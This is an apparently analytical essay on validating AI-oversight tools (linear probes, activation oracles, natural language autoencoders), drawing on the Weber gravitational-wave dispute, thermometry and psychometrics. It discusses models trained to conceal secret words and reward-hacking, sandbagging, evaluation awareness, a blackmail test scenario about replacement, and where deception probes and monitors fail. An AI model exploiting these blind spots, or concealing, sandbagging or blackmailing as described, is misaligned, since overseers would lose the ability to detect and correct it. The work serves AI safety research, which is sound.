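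The experimenter knows the right answer for these injected signals because she supplied them, so nobody has to know whether real waves exist. Collins replied that they offer a way out of the circle only if the pulse affects the detector as a real wave would. An electrostatic pulse pushes on one end of the bar, whereas a gravitational wave acts on all of it. One physicist worried enough about this difference to build a small rotating bar, which would disturb his detector by gravity instead. Collins believes that Weber could have defended himself for longer if he had refused to accept the electrostatic test.

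Weber also defended his results by suggesting that a bar might store energy that a weak wave could release, which would make it far more sensitive than anyone supposed. To test this, Drever's group spent two months injecting pulses too small to detect, and none became detectable. They then injected five equal pulses in a row. If the bar had stored energy, the first pulse should have used it up and produced the largest signal, but all five signals were about the same size.

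That episode favours Franklin's reading of the Weber affair. Collins is right that logic never forced anyone to give up on Weber's detector, but anyone who still believed in it had to suppose that it responded to real waves while missing every artificial one, and the suggested reason for this difference failed when tested. In the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Franklin concedes that the case is unusual, because in most experiments nobody doubts that the test signal resembles the real one. He and Collins have since moved closer. In *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement* (Franklin and Collins, 2016), they agree that social factors play a part in which results scientists believe, but they still disagree about how the Weber affair ended.

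Later teams injected signals to test themselves as well as their equipment. LIGO's managers twice secretly added fake signals to the data, and Collins watched the physicists argue over what they had seen. He found that even with a planted signal, the physicists could not settle the question from the data until they agreed on how to interpret it. On 14 September 2015, LIGO made the first detection that the field accepted.

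### Planted beliefs as test signals

For an activation readout, the closest equivalent to injecting a pulse is training a model to believe or want something, then checking whether the readout detects it. Mallen and colleagues did this with their quirky models, and tests with the models that concealed a secret word followed the same method.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a more demanding version with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the pair of models that describes activations in text. The target was a Claude Haiku 3.5 model trained on invented documents about an Oxford study. The study supposedly listed 52 preferences of reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these preferences and to conceal this. An AI agent then had to work out why the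 target behaved oddly.

Agents with the NLA could find the cause without access to the target's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Typically, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and applied the NLA to the reply. The NLA's output described the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases, and sometimes named the Oxford study. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

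However, the success depended partly on knowing the answer. The researchers read activations from just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not the reward model. An overseer investigating an unknown goal would have no earlier finding to show which layer to read.

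Collins's objection to the electrostatic pulses applies here too, since planted beliefs may differ from natural ones. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that when researchers pushed a model's activations very slightly towards the concept of a pirate, an activation oracle detected the change before it showed in the text. The same oracles did poorly on most questions about a model's ordinary reasoning. Training a trait into a model may leave a similar push, but a strong and constant one. If so, an oracle's success at finding planted secrets may not show that it can read natural beliefs, just as a bar's response to electrostatic pulses may not show that it can detect gravitational waves. The sleeper agents' trait may also have left such a push, since even a random direction could sometimes detect it.

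If a readout misses a belief that researchers planted in the model, the overseer has a strong reason to distrust the readout. If it finds the belief, the overseer learns that it can detect that kind of signal, but still has to ask how closely natural beliefs resemble planted ones.

Unlike Weber's instrument, activation oracles and NLAs usually start out as copies of what they are meant to read. Another team trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained oracles on these models' activations. An oracle built from a model that hid "leaf" became worse at finding "leaf" but still read other words well. A linear probe on the oracle's own activations could still recover the word, so the oracle had the information but failed to report it, usually while answering confidently. This failure is not inevitable, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLA also started from the model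 it was investigating and did reveal the planted study. But an overseer who suspects a model of concealment should prefer a reader that never learned to conceal the same thing.

### Control tasks and causal tests

Even a probe that finds a planted property may have learned it from the labels instead of finding it already represented in the activations. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to detect this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), when language models were much smaller. Researchers at the time trained probes to recognize parts of speech and took high accuracy as evidence that the model represented grammar. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probes to predict it. Because the labels were random, a probe could succeed only by memorizing each word's label.

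They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. A linear probe scored about 97% on parts of speech and 71% on the random labels. A more complex probe matched it on parts of speech but scored 93% on the random labels. The complex probe's accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about the model, because that probe could have learned almost any labelling of the same words.

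Control tasks show how much of a probe's result could come from the probe itself, but not whether the model uses what the probe finds, which was Herrmann and Levinstein's last standard for a belief. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by adding the probe's direction to the activations (called steering) or removing it, then comparing the effect on the model's behaviour with the effect of doing the same with a random direction.

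The direction associated with refusing harmful requests does well on such tests. Adding it makes models refuse harmless requests. In one experiment, removing it cut the refusal rate from 79% to 47%, while removing a random direction changed the rate by two percentage points. One probe for evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition that it is being tested, did worse. It detected this awareness with an AUROC of about 0.83, but steering along its direction reproduced less than 5% of the behaviour that the awareness was supposed to explain.

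A probe that fails in this way may still be reading something real. The model may represent that it is in a test without acting on it, or it may store the information in more than one place. But an overseer can't use such a probe to explain why the model behaved as it did.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA is much harder to validate than a probe, because it produces whole paragraphs that each contain several claims, while a probe has only one label to check.

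The first of its two models, the activation verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description z. The second, the activation reconstructor, sees only z and produces its own estimate of the activation, ĥ. Training reduces the reconstruction loss

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one, averaged over many pieces of text. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

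FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average produces an error of 0.5 and the NLA produces an error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

Both models begin as copies of the model under study, and at first the verbalizer writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would represent internally at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the guesses. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They then trained the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, giving more reward to descriptions that allowed a closer reconstruction of the activation, while the reconstructor continued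 to learn from the same descriptions. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

This process doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable, so the two models could in principle have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

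The researchers also tested the descriptions causally. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break before the second line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, edited the related words, and used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations. When they added the difference between the two to the model's activation, the model ended the poem with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

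A second edit is better evidence, because the words added to the description could not have leaked into the answer. The model was told to give a random odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The tendency to give even numbers was fragile, though, and didn't recur when the researchers tried the task through Anthropic's public interface.

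### Regnault's test of agreement

The history of the thermometer suggests a way to check, without knowing the true value, whether a high FVE means that the descriptions are right. Hasok Chang, a philosopher of science, tells this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

To convert the height of mercury in a tube into a temperature, physicists of the early nineteenth century needed to know how mercury expands as it warms, and they could learn that only with a thermometer they already trusted. In practice, thermometer makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water as 0 and 100 and divided the space between them evenly. Mercury and alcohol thermometers made this way agree at 0 and 100 but not in between. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol thermometer reads about 44.

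One early proposal was to mix equal amounts of freezing and boiling water and see which thermometer read 50. The mercury thermometer came closest. But 50 is the right answer only if water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms, and nobody could check that without an accurate thermometer.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers without knowing the true temperature. An object has only one temperature at a time, so thermometers of the same type should at least agree with each other, a requirement he called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed this test because the glass expands as well as the mercury, and tubes made of different glass gave readings several degrees apart at high temperatures. Air thermometers continued to agree even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities, so he chose air.

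Agreement among air thermometers did not prove them right, since they could all have been wrong in the same way. But Regnault had ruled out a rival thermometer while assuming almost nothing about heat, and that was enough for physicists to continue their work. The theory of heat they developed with such instruments later gave them an independent definition of temperature, which they could use to correct the air thermometer.

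Regnault's method is easy to apply to readouts. Overseers can build the instrument several times, vary something that shouldn't matter, and compare the results. One team did nearly this with NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one in the usual way, but for another they told Claude to write descriptions that were related to the text but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century.

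After the full training, the NLA that had started from false descriptions reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the normal one. Yet 99.3% of its claims were implausible, meaning that they were not true of the text or of the world. The normal NLA did better, but only 7.6% of its claims were plausible at the end of training, down from 21% before reinforcement learning. Two instruments of the same type, with nearly the same FVE, therefore gave different accounts of the same activations, a larger disagreement than the one that led Regnault to reject mercury thermometers.

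False descriptions can rebuild an activation so well partly because Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it was inventing other things, and that word matters most for reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which is about the last word, reached 0.67. The false claims also tended to stay close to the right subject, and the reconstructor could have learned what usually accompanied them.

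Training removes some kinds of error. When the same team added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting description, the sentence disappeared within a hundred steps because it took up space without helping the reconstruction. False claims that vary with the text can help the reconstruction, so they remain. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 makes far more true claims, but its FVE is only 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen version. An overseer should therefore not treat a good reconstruction score as evidence that a description is true.

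### Construct validity and evaluation awareness

Comparing instruments is little help if there is only one, or if they all share a fault. Psychologists faced this problem when they tried to measure anxiety or intelligence, which nobody can observe directly and for which no test is an accepted standard. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the standard account in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

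Cronbach and Meehl proposed writing down how the property should behave if the theory about it is correct. For instance, anxiety should be higher before an operation than afterwards, and a calming drug should reduce it. They called the full set of these statements, which connect the hidden property to things people can observe, a nomological network. A test gains construct validity as its scores match the network's predictions. A single failed prediction cannot show whether the test measures something else, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was flawed.

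Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed this plan, without using its name, when they tested whether an NLA can detect evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's replies and got an NLA description for each. If a grader found evaluation awareness in any of the 50 descriptions, they counted the transcript as aware. Two of the researchers marked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

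They then made three changes that should affect how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

| Change | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare tests with real use | More awareness in tests | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests; 4% (2 of 50) on coding transcripts from real use |
| Push activations towards or away from awareness | The measure moves the same way | It did on all six tests |
| Rewrite test questions to be more realistic | Less awareness | Equal or lower on all 11 tests, several within noise |

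On seven of the ten tests above 5%, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Both of the flagged coding transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the NLA had identified the subject correctly but attributed the wrong belief to the model.

The steering result is the least convincing of the three. The researchers made their steering direction from a prompt telling the model that it was being tested, and they added it to the activations at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. This is close to inserting a signal and then detecting it. The comparison with real use has a different weakness, since tests differ from ordinary traffic in many ways. Making the same question more realistic addresses some of that, but the effects were small. Together, the three results are better evidence than any one of them, because an instrument that only recognized the style of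 test questions would not be expected to respond to steering.

One prediction failed in a well-known safety test, where the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and that he is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. Across the test, the NLA found awareness of being tested less often than the model stated it openly. The NLA seemed to succeed in one transcript, where Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test, but the NLA's description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The researchers attribute the overall shortfall mainly to sampling, since 50 tokens can easily miss one remark in a reply thousands of tokens long. But they also found that descriptions of tokens right beside such a remark did not express awareness, which sampling can't explain.

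In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, the fault could lie in the instrument, the theory or the experiment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude only that the measure rises and falls with the model's belief that it is being tested, so it can compare one test with another but isn't calibrated. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test. And if a description doesn't mention awareness, an overseer cannot conclude that the model was unaware.

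### How often the descriptions are false

The discussion so far has concerned rates over many transcripts. In a dispute, the overseer is more likely to have a few paragraphs about one reply and needs to know which claims in them to believe.

Claims about the text a model was reading are easier to check than claims about what it was thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary documents and had another model compare each of its claims with the source. The text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about particular people, places or other entities, and 24% of claims about specific details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were related to the text's subject. For example, on a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the text never mentioned.

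Someone who reads that a model "suspects the user is testing its honesty about a drug dose" should therefore put some trust in the theme of suspicion and very little in the detail about the drug. Even this assumes that the NLA is as reliable about a model's thoughts as it is about the text the model reads. It might be less reliable about thoughts, and nobody has a way to measure that.

The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred across tokens were more likely to be true. They use this check in practice, including when they investigated why Opus 4.6 had misreported a tool's result. Deleting a claim and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets helps only a little. True claims mattered more to the reconstruction on average, but the measurements were too noisy to judge any single claim.

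Descriptions of neighbouring tokens are not independent evidence, because the tokens' activations overlap and the same verbalizer reads them all. A mistaken assumption could therefore recur across them. Stronger support comes from outside the NLA. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the NLA's descriptions repeatedly referred to Russian well before the reply began. This led the researchers to guess that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer. They searched the training data and found such examples.

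### Activation oracles and nearby text

Activation oracles add another source of error because they can produce a plausible answer based on the wording of the question. An NLA gets no such cue about what its reader hopes to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rephrasing shifted their oracles' scores by about 10%.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models on problems in mathematics, physics and logic, and 49.4% of their answers were vague or generic. An answer like "The model is uncertain about its calculations" fits almost any calculation, so no evidence could count against it. The specific answers were often wrong. When asked what a model was considering while it worked out how to arrange plates around a table, the oracle answered that the model was arranging the letters of "BANANA". For a puzzle about melting ice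 cubes, the oracle mentioned the number of eggs that two hens had laid.

Correct answers were also hard to interpret, because an oracle can get them by recovering the surrounding text. The researchers call this text inversion and attribute it to how the oracles were trained. Much of that training consists of identifying words near the point an activation comes from.

They designed three tasks in which nearby text couldn't help the oracle. In one, a model was about to answer a sum without writing out its working, and the oracle had to predict the answer. It kept giving 10 and 12, whether the answer was 138 or −8369. In another, the oracle had to tell whether a model had changed its answer to please the user, and its best AUROC was only about 0.6.

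In the third task, the researchers gave a model either a complete problem or one with a crucial fact missing. The oracle read the model's activations at a point where the words were identical in both cases, so only the model's internal state could differ. The oracle reported missing information for 59% of the complete problems and 57% of the incomplete ones, and it gave the same answer for both problems in 53 of 54 pairs.

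An editing experiment supported the same conclusion. Models that reason in writing sometimes stop and reconsider, and the oracle had to explain why. The researchers took 15 cases that the oracle had explained correctly and edited the earlier reasoning so that the model stopped for a different reason. They left the words unchanged at the point where the activations were read. The oracle updated its answer correctly in eight cases, and in all eight it repeated a keyword from just before that point.

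Given four possible reasons for a model's change of course, the oracles chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the same few words, though there were just 15 questions. The conference version of the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, predicts that better training will fix many of the faults. It also recommends asking the oracle the same question without giving it the activations, a check that any overseer can request. On politically censored topics in Chinese models, the answers without activations were as good or better, because the oracle was itself a Qwen model and could supply the facts on its own. When an answer the oracle could give without the activations contradicts an expert, the overseer should treat it as a second language model's opinion, not as evidence from inside the model being studied.

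## Whether a probe's accuracy carries over to new domains

Suppose the hospital's malignancy probe has passed every test its builders could think of, all on scans from their own hospital. A second hospital, with older scanners and sicker patients, starts using the probe, and a radiologist there disagrees with one of its readings. The overseer's accuracy figures come from the first hospital. Researchers call this problem domain shift, a difference between the data used to build or check an instrument and the data it is later used on.

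### Ranking, threshold and calibration

Domain shift can damage a probe's ranking, threshold or calibration, and can damage one without the others. The ranking is intact if deceptive answers still tend to score higher than honest ones, which AUROC measures. The threshold is intact if it still gives roughly the false positive rate the builders intended. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors for prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training, points out that builders typically set thresholds on curated harmless prompts, which can differ substantially from what real users write. Calibration is intact if, for example, about 80% of answers that score 0.8 are still deceptive.

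Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far calibration has slipped. To calculate it, sort the answers into groups with similar outputs. In each group, find the gap between the average output and the share of answers that really are deceptive. Then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × |average output in group k − share deceptive in group k|,

where nₖ is the number of answers in group k and n is the total. The table shows an invented probe that scores 100 answers in its original domain and 100 in a new one, with the same spread of outputs in both.

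| Probe output | Answers | Average output | Deceptive in the original domain | Deceptive in the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 0.10 | 6 (12%) | 1 (2%) |
| Middle | 30 | 0.50 | 14 (47%) | 6 (20%) |
| High | 20 | 0.90 | 18 (90%) | 10 (50%) |

In the original domain the gaps are 0.02, 0.03 and 0, which gives an ECE of about 0.02. In the new domain they are 0.08, 0.30 and 0.40, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.21. An answer that scores 0.9 there is as likely to be honest as deceptive. If the overseer flags only the high group, the false positive rate also rises, from 3% (2 of 62 honest answers) to 12% (10 of 83). The AUROC, counting ties as half, is 0.83 in both domains, so someone who checked only that would miss both changes.

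A probe can also be well calibrated but useless for telling deceptive answers from honest ones. In the new domain, 17% of answers are deceptive, so a probe that gave every answer a score of 0.17 would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found a pattern much like the one in the table. Their probe, a difference of means on a small Llama model, detects violations of written rules such as data protection law, and they tested it across 20 regulatory domains. Moving it from one domain to another lowered the AUROC only from 0.952 to 0.943, but raised the ECE from 0.023 to 0.156. Thresholds carried over worst. When one threshold was fixed across domains, the setting meant to catch 95% of violations gave false positive rates of 77% to 94%.

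The probe's ranking also failed when the shift was larger. Sadhu and colleagues pooled regulatory data with collections of unsafe requests and replies, then left out one family of data at a time. On the missing family, the AUROC fell to about chance (0.55 and 0.48). When they left out only one collection at a time, the probe averaged 0.728, but a classifier that only counted words did equally well, so some of the probe's transfer may have come from vocabulary.

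### Deception probes

The best-known results on deception come from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and on responses to short role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in more realistic situations, including one where the model concealed insider trading and another where it sandbagged, or deliberately did badly on a safety test. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probe detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

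It is impressive that these probes carried over from simple examples to realistic ones, but the 1% false positive rate comes from chat that had nothing to do with deception. An honest trader's account of a lucky trade is much easier to mistake for a lie than a recipe is, so the rate on such accounts could be far higher. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider the probes promising for monitoring but not yet a robust defence.

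Most flags would be wrong even if the figures carried over exactly. Suppose 10 of 10,000 exchanges are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of deceptive exchanges will flag 9.5 of them on average. With a false positive rate of 1%, it will also flag about 100 of the 9,990 honest ones. Only about 9% of the roughly 109 flags would be correct. If domain shift raised the false positive rate to 5%, that share would drop to about 2%. At the 1% rate, the probe is still useful because it narrows 10,000 exchanges to about 109 while missing almost none of the deceptive ones. But an expert who dismissed every flag unread would be right more than nine times in ten, so a good record of overruling the probe is weak evidence of the expert's skill.

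In 2026 one researcher tested how well the ranking holds on smaller models. The researcher first reproduced all nine of Apollo's published AUROC values from its released scores, then trained similar probes on five open models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. The researcher trained each probe on one of three Apollo datasets (role-playing, insider trading or sandbagging) and tested it on new examples from that dataset and on the other two datasets. The average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on the same dataset, but 0.468 over the 30 tests on a different dataset, which is slightly worse than guessing.

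Probes trained on role-playing did especially badly on sandbagging, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. They usually scored honest answers higher than sandbagged ones. Reversing the scores would turn 0.157 into 0.843, but overseers would need labelled cases of sandbagging to know that the scores should be reversed. The role-playing data are free dialogue and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have picked up differences in format or style.

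The researcher cautions that this doesn't show that Apollo's results for the 70-billion-parameter model are wrong. The small models also read responses the large model had written, instead of deceiving anyone themselves, so their activations may have contained less deception to find.

Yoo and Skapars (2026) ran one of the same tests in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* and got a different result. Their role-playing probe for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.606 on sandbagging, while the other researcher's probe for that model scored 0.157. The two probes read different layers, one about halfway through the model and the other about a quarter, and there may have been other differences. Details that an overseer would rarely ask about can apparently determine whether a probe is weakly informative on new data or tends to rank examples in the wrong order.

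Yoo and Skapars also studied why probes fail to carry over. They broke the role-playing activations down into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and kept the first 100. They then used labelled examples from the new dataset to search for a small set of components on which a probe trained only on role-playing would work. Sets of 8 to 15 components raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 on reports that concealed insider trading and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. The activations therefore contained a signal that the datasets shared, but the ordinary probe had relied mostly on other components.

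An overseer facing a new domain usually lacks the labels for such a search. As a substitute, Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each component from the texts that scored highest and lowest on it, then rate how likely the component was to apply elsewhere. Keeping the 19 top-rated components gave 0.881 on the insider trading reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

Deception may also not be one thing that a single probe can detect. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while matching a probe to each kind of deception improved it by up to 0.108. They chose the matches after seeing the results, so the second figure is an upper bound, although tests on synthetic data suggest that developers could reach it if they knew the kind of deception in advance. They advise organisations to decide which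 kinds they are worried about and use a probe for each. When a probe and an expert disagree, an overseer should therefore ask which kind of deception the probe was trained on and whether the expert is judging the same kind.

### Long inputs

Sometimes the subject stays the same and only the form of the input changes. The probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini had to find requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts of up to about a million tokens, but training on prompts that long takes a lot of compute. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all the tokens missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. A 90-token attack makes up one ten-thousandth of a 900,000-token prompt, so it has little effect on the average. The probe flagged only 0.5% of harmless long prompts, so anyone who checked only for false alarms would have thought it was working well.

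Scoring a prompt by its most suspicious tokens avoids this dilution, but it gives a long harmless prompt hundreds of thousands of chances to be flagged by mistake. One probe of this type caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise design that takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest. Although they trained it only on short prompts, it missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the harmless long prompts. Training a probe directly on long prompts cut the misses to 1.34% but cost 22 times as much.

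Neither remedy fully corrected the probe's errors under the other shifts. The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, and 42% of those that a language model had disguised as part of a story. A developer who says that a probe "generalizes" should therefore be able to name the shifts under which it remained accurate.

### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

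*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, October 2026) tested probes for harmful requests on four open models. The training set contained 450 prompts, with the same alarming words in harmless and harmful ones, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program, and "How can I kill a person?" The probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on new types of prompt from this set, but 0.67 to 0.84 on prompts from an independent collection.

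The threshold carried over much less well. Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in the first set, but it caught only 19% to 34% of those in the second, because the probes gave them lower scores. In a separate test with the default threshold of 0.5, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sounded harmful but weren't, but at most 3% of everyday requests, such as asking for tips on staying healthy.

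Tsatsos also applied each probe, without retraining, to two models that developers had made from the original: a chat model and a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger one. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUROC on the first prompt set changed by less than 0.03. The default threshold carried over less well, and on the reasoning models it flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A developer can probably keep a probe when it updates a model in this way, but should recalibrate the threshold.

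These prompts matter because disputed cases are likely to resemble them. An expert and a probe will usually agree about text that is plainly harmful or plainly innocent, so their disagreements will tend to concern the cases in between. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) measured how much harder such cases are for five probes. The probes separated a broad mix of harmful and harmless requests almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.996. On 70 closely matched pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, their AUROCs were between 0.701 and 0.860, and at the original thresholds they flagged 48 to 69 of the 70 harmless requests. Choosing new thresholds on matched pairs still left error rates of 23% to 33%, so the original thresholds were not the only source of error.

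Even a probe with a high AUROC in the new domain can fail at the threshold chosen for it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes a test in which an AI agent reads a document containing planted malicious instructions, and a probe predicts whether the agent will follow them. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92. At the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases where the agent followed the instructions, because all the scores, harmful and harmless, fell below that threshold. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, produced 18.7% and 20%.

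### Truthfulness and unfamiliar wording

In most of these failures, the activations might still have contained information that a better probe could find. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether domain shift can weaken the representation itself. They altered the wording of true and false statements in ways that should not change what a competent reader knows about them. They added typos, translated the statements into French and Spanish, negated them, and put them in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). They then trained and tested a new probe on each kind of altered statement, so a low score could not result from a mismatch between the training and test wording.

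Probes for Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form. The AUROC fell as the wording became less familiar to the model, as estimated from perplexity, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. The same decline appeared in ten models from four families and on four sets of questions, and it was steepest on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. It appeared even on questions the model answered correctly, and larger models were no more robust.

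When Haller and colleagues asked the model directly whether each simple statement was true, unfamiliar wording made its answers deteriorate somewhat faster than the linear probe's. The probe's decline was therefore not a reason to trust the model's answers instead.

A truth probe that works on textbook sentences may do worse on a radiologist's hurried notes. If the model no longer clearly separates true from false in such notes, a new threshold will not help, and retraining the probe may not help much either.

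### Confidence estimates and rare positives

Some probes have carried over well. Companies now often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better, and these judges tend to be more confident than they should be. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained linear probes to predict from a judge's activations whether its verdict was right. Training minimized the Brier score,

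average of (predicted probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. This rewards a probe for giving accurate probabilities and not only for putting cases in the right order. The training material came from a collection of about 23,000 comparisons that covered mathematics, coding, general knowledge and everyday requests in many languages.

The researchers then tested the probes on two benchmarks not used in training. The table compares the ECE of the probes with that of the judges' stated confidence, for two of the judges.

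| Judge | JudgeBench, stated | JudgeBench, probe | RewardBench, stated | RewardBench, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.045 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.059 | 0.027 | 0.106 |

On JudgeBench, the probes were much better calibrated than the judges' stated confidence for all six judges with a conventional architecture. On RewardBench, the probes were worse calibrated for all six. RewardBench's questions are easier, so the judges were usually right and their high stated confidence happened to match their accuracy, while the probes' confidence estimates were too low. Radharapu and colleagues argue that underconfidence is better than overconfidence where mistakes have serious consequences. I would hesitate to generalize from one easy benchmark to all of them, but the JudgeBench result shows that calibration can carry over to a substantially different domain.

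 The breadth of the training data may be part of the reason.

Deception probes have a different problem because developers have few confirmed cases to train them on. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers using one to ten positive examples and either an equally small number of negatives or all they had (1,750 legitimate emails or 340 honest answers). Using all the negatives raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on both tasks. Adding positive examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but adding large numbers of them made the probes worse. Probes on larger models also tended to need fewer examples.

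This suits an overseer who has thousands of ordinary exchanges and three proven lies. But the gain did not clearly extend to a new domain. When Tyagi and Heimersheim moved the spam probes from emails to text messages, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by only 0.012, and the probes caught slightly less spam at a 1% false positive rate. Spam is also a much simpler concept than deception.

### The pulse oximeter

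The pulse oximeter is a well-documented case of a medical instrument that was tested mostly on one group and used on everyone. It shines red and infrared light through a fingertip and estimates blood oxygen from how much of each gets through. Manufacturers calibrated it on volunteers, most of them light-skinned, whose blood they also sampled directly. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2013 asked for at least ten volunteers, and only two of them, or 15% of a larger group, needed to have dark skin.

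In a 2020 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken within minutes of them. They looked at readings between 92% and 96%, which usually reassure a doctor. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the blood sample showed a dangerously low oxygen level, below 88%, for 11.7% of these readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. In a second set of data from many hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

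For Black patients, a higher oximeter reading still generally meant more oxygen, but the same reading carried about three times the risk of a dangerously low level as it did for white patients. A threshold that was reasonably safe for white patients was therefore much less safe for Black patients. A doctor who thought a Black patient looked worse than the reading indicated had more reason to doubt it than the device's overall accuracy figures suggested.

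The FDA warned about the problem in 2021. In January 2025 it published draft guidance that would raise the minimum number of volunteers to 150 and require a wide range of measured skin tones. Manufacturers have since begun to advertise their results across skin tones. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the agency cleared a Philips sensor in July 2026 with an error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones.

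A monitor for AI models can have a low error rate overall but a high one in a particular domain. In the test with planted instructions, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports that a monitor of the visible text had a false alarm rate of 2.67% overall but 14.29% on tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging service. An overseer should therefore ask for a probe's results in the domain in dispute, even if that domain was part of a larger test.

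### What a local check requires

If nobody has those results, somebody has to test the probe on domain cases whose true status they know. How many cases they need depends on which property they are checking.

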